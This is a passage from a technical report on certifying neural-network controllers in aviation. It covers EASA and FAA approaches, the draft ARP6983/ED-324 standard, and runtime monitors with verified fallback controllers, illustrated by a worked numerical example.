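Bezzecchi and colleagues also explain why the usual tests for aircraft software are not enough. Those tests measure how much of the code has run, but a single input can run all of a neural network's code. In the running example, a test at x = 0 runs the same instructions as a test at x = 4 but does not show what happens at x = 4.

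EASA is still developing its rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) also stressed monitoring after deployment, since changes in the data or the operating context can degrade a model's performance.

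Two industry standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, are writing a companion standard, designated ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. Their committee presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes Draft 7 as treating a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including worked use cases, are due in June 2027.

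The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also excludes functions graded A or B on aviation's scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not initially accept learned components at A or B either. Both the draft and EASA would therefore exclude a neural network in a primary flight control system for now, even if its developers had proved it correct at every state.

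The United States has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Its submission to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described the network's architecture and intended use, the training data and process, and the trained model's test results. Collins and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy existing rules. The agreement does not show what the FAA would require for a network that steers an aircraft, because this function is at level D and the pilot can ignore its advice. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), a NASA report, lists useful kinds of evidence but does not settle how much is enough at each level of criticality.

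### Monitors and fallback controllers

A network needs less safety evidence if another component can overrule it. In a common design, often called the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks each command from the network before it reaches the actuator. If the command could lead to an unsafe state, the system switches to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified. ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, includes a "safety cage" architecture in its machine-learning handbook.

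In the running example, the fallback can be the target controller, which takes every state in [−4, 4] into [−3.8, 3.8]. At each step the monitor computes 1.2x + u, where u is the network's proposed input. It accepts u if the result lies in [−4, 4] and u is within the input limits. Otherwise it applies the fallback. If the state starts in [−4, 4], either choice keeps it there at the next step, so by induction it never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights.

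The faulty three-neuron network is safe in this arrangement. At x = 4 it proposes 0, the monitor predicts 4.8, and the fallback moves the state to 3.8 instead. The all-zero network is also safe, but it controls the system poorly. Starting from 1, the state grows to 3.58, and the fallback then brings it down to 3.30. The state grows until the fallback acts again, and it keeps moving between 3 and 4 without settling.

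The case therefore does not need to prove that the network keeps the state in range, or that a network with this property exists. Retraining the network or rounding inside it no longer invalidates this part of the argument, as long as the monitor switches when an output is missing or invalid. If the case claims that the state settles or that the network saves energy, it still needs evidence for those claims.

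The remaining safety evidence must cover the monitor, the fallback, the sensors and the plant model. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.25 but the monitor's model uses 1.2. At x = 3.3 the all-zero network outputs 0, and the monitor predicts a next state of 3.96 and accepts the input. The state moves to 4.125, where even the strongest correction cannot stop it from growing. The monitor can prevent this by accepting an input only if the predicted next state is in [−3.8, 3.8]. For any state in [−4, 4], an error of 0.05 in the growth factor changes the next state by at most 0.2, so both the accepted inputs and the fallback keep the state in that range.

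The fallback must also run within one sampling period, which may rule out the original MPC law. A simple linear controller is fast, but its proof may cover fewer states. For example, the fallback u = −x satisfies the input limits only when x is in [−1, 1]. A monitor that relies on this proof would have to keep the state in that interval, which excludes most of the safe range.

Frameworks differ in how much credit they give a developer for a fallback. Hawkins and colleagues accept less evidence for the network when components that do not use machine learning provide redundancy. In EASA's approach, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, a learned component must fully meet its assigned assurance level, and being part of a larger system does not by itself lower that requirement. EASA is exploring run-time monitors, among other methods, as an accepted way to meet its objectives.
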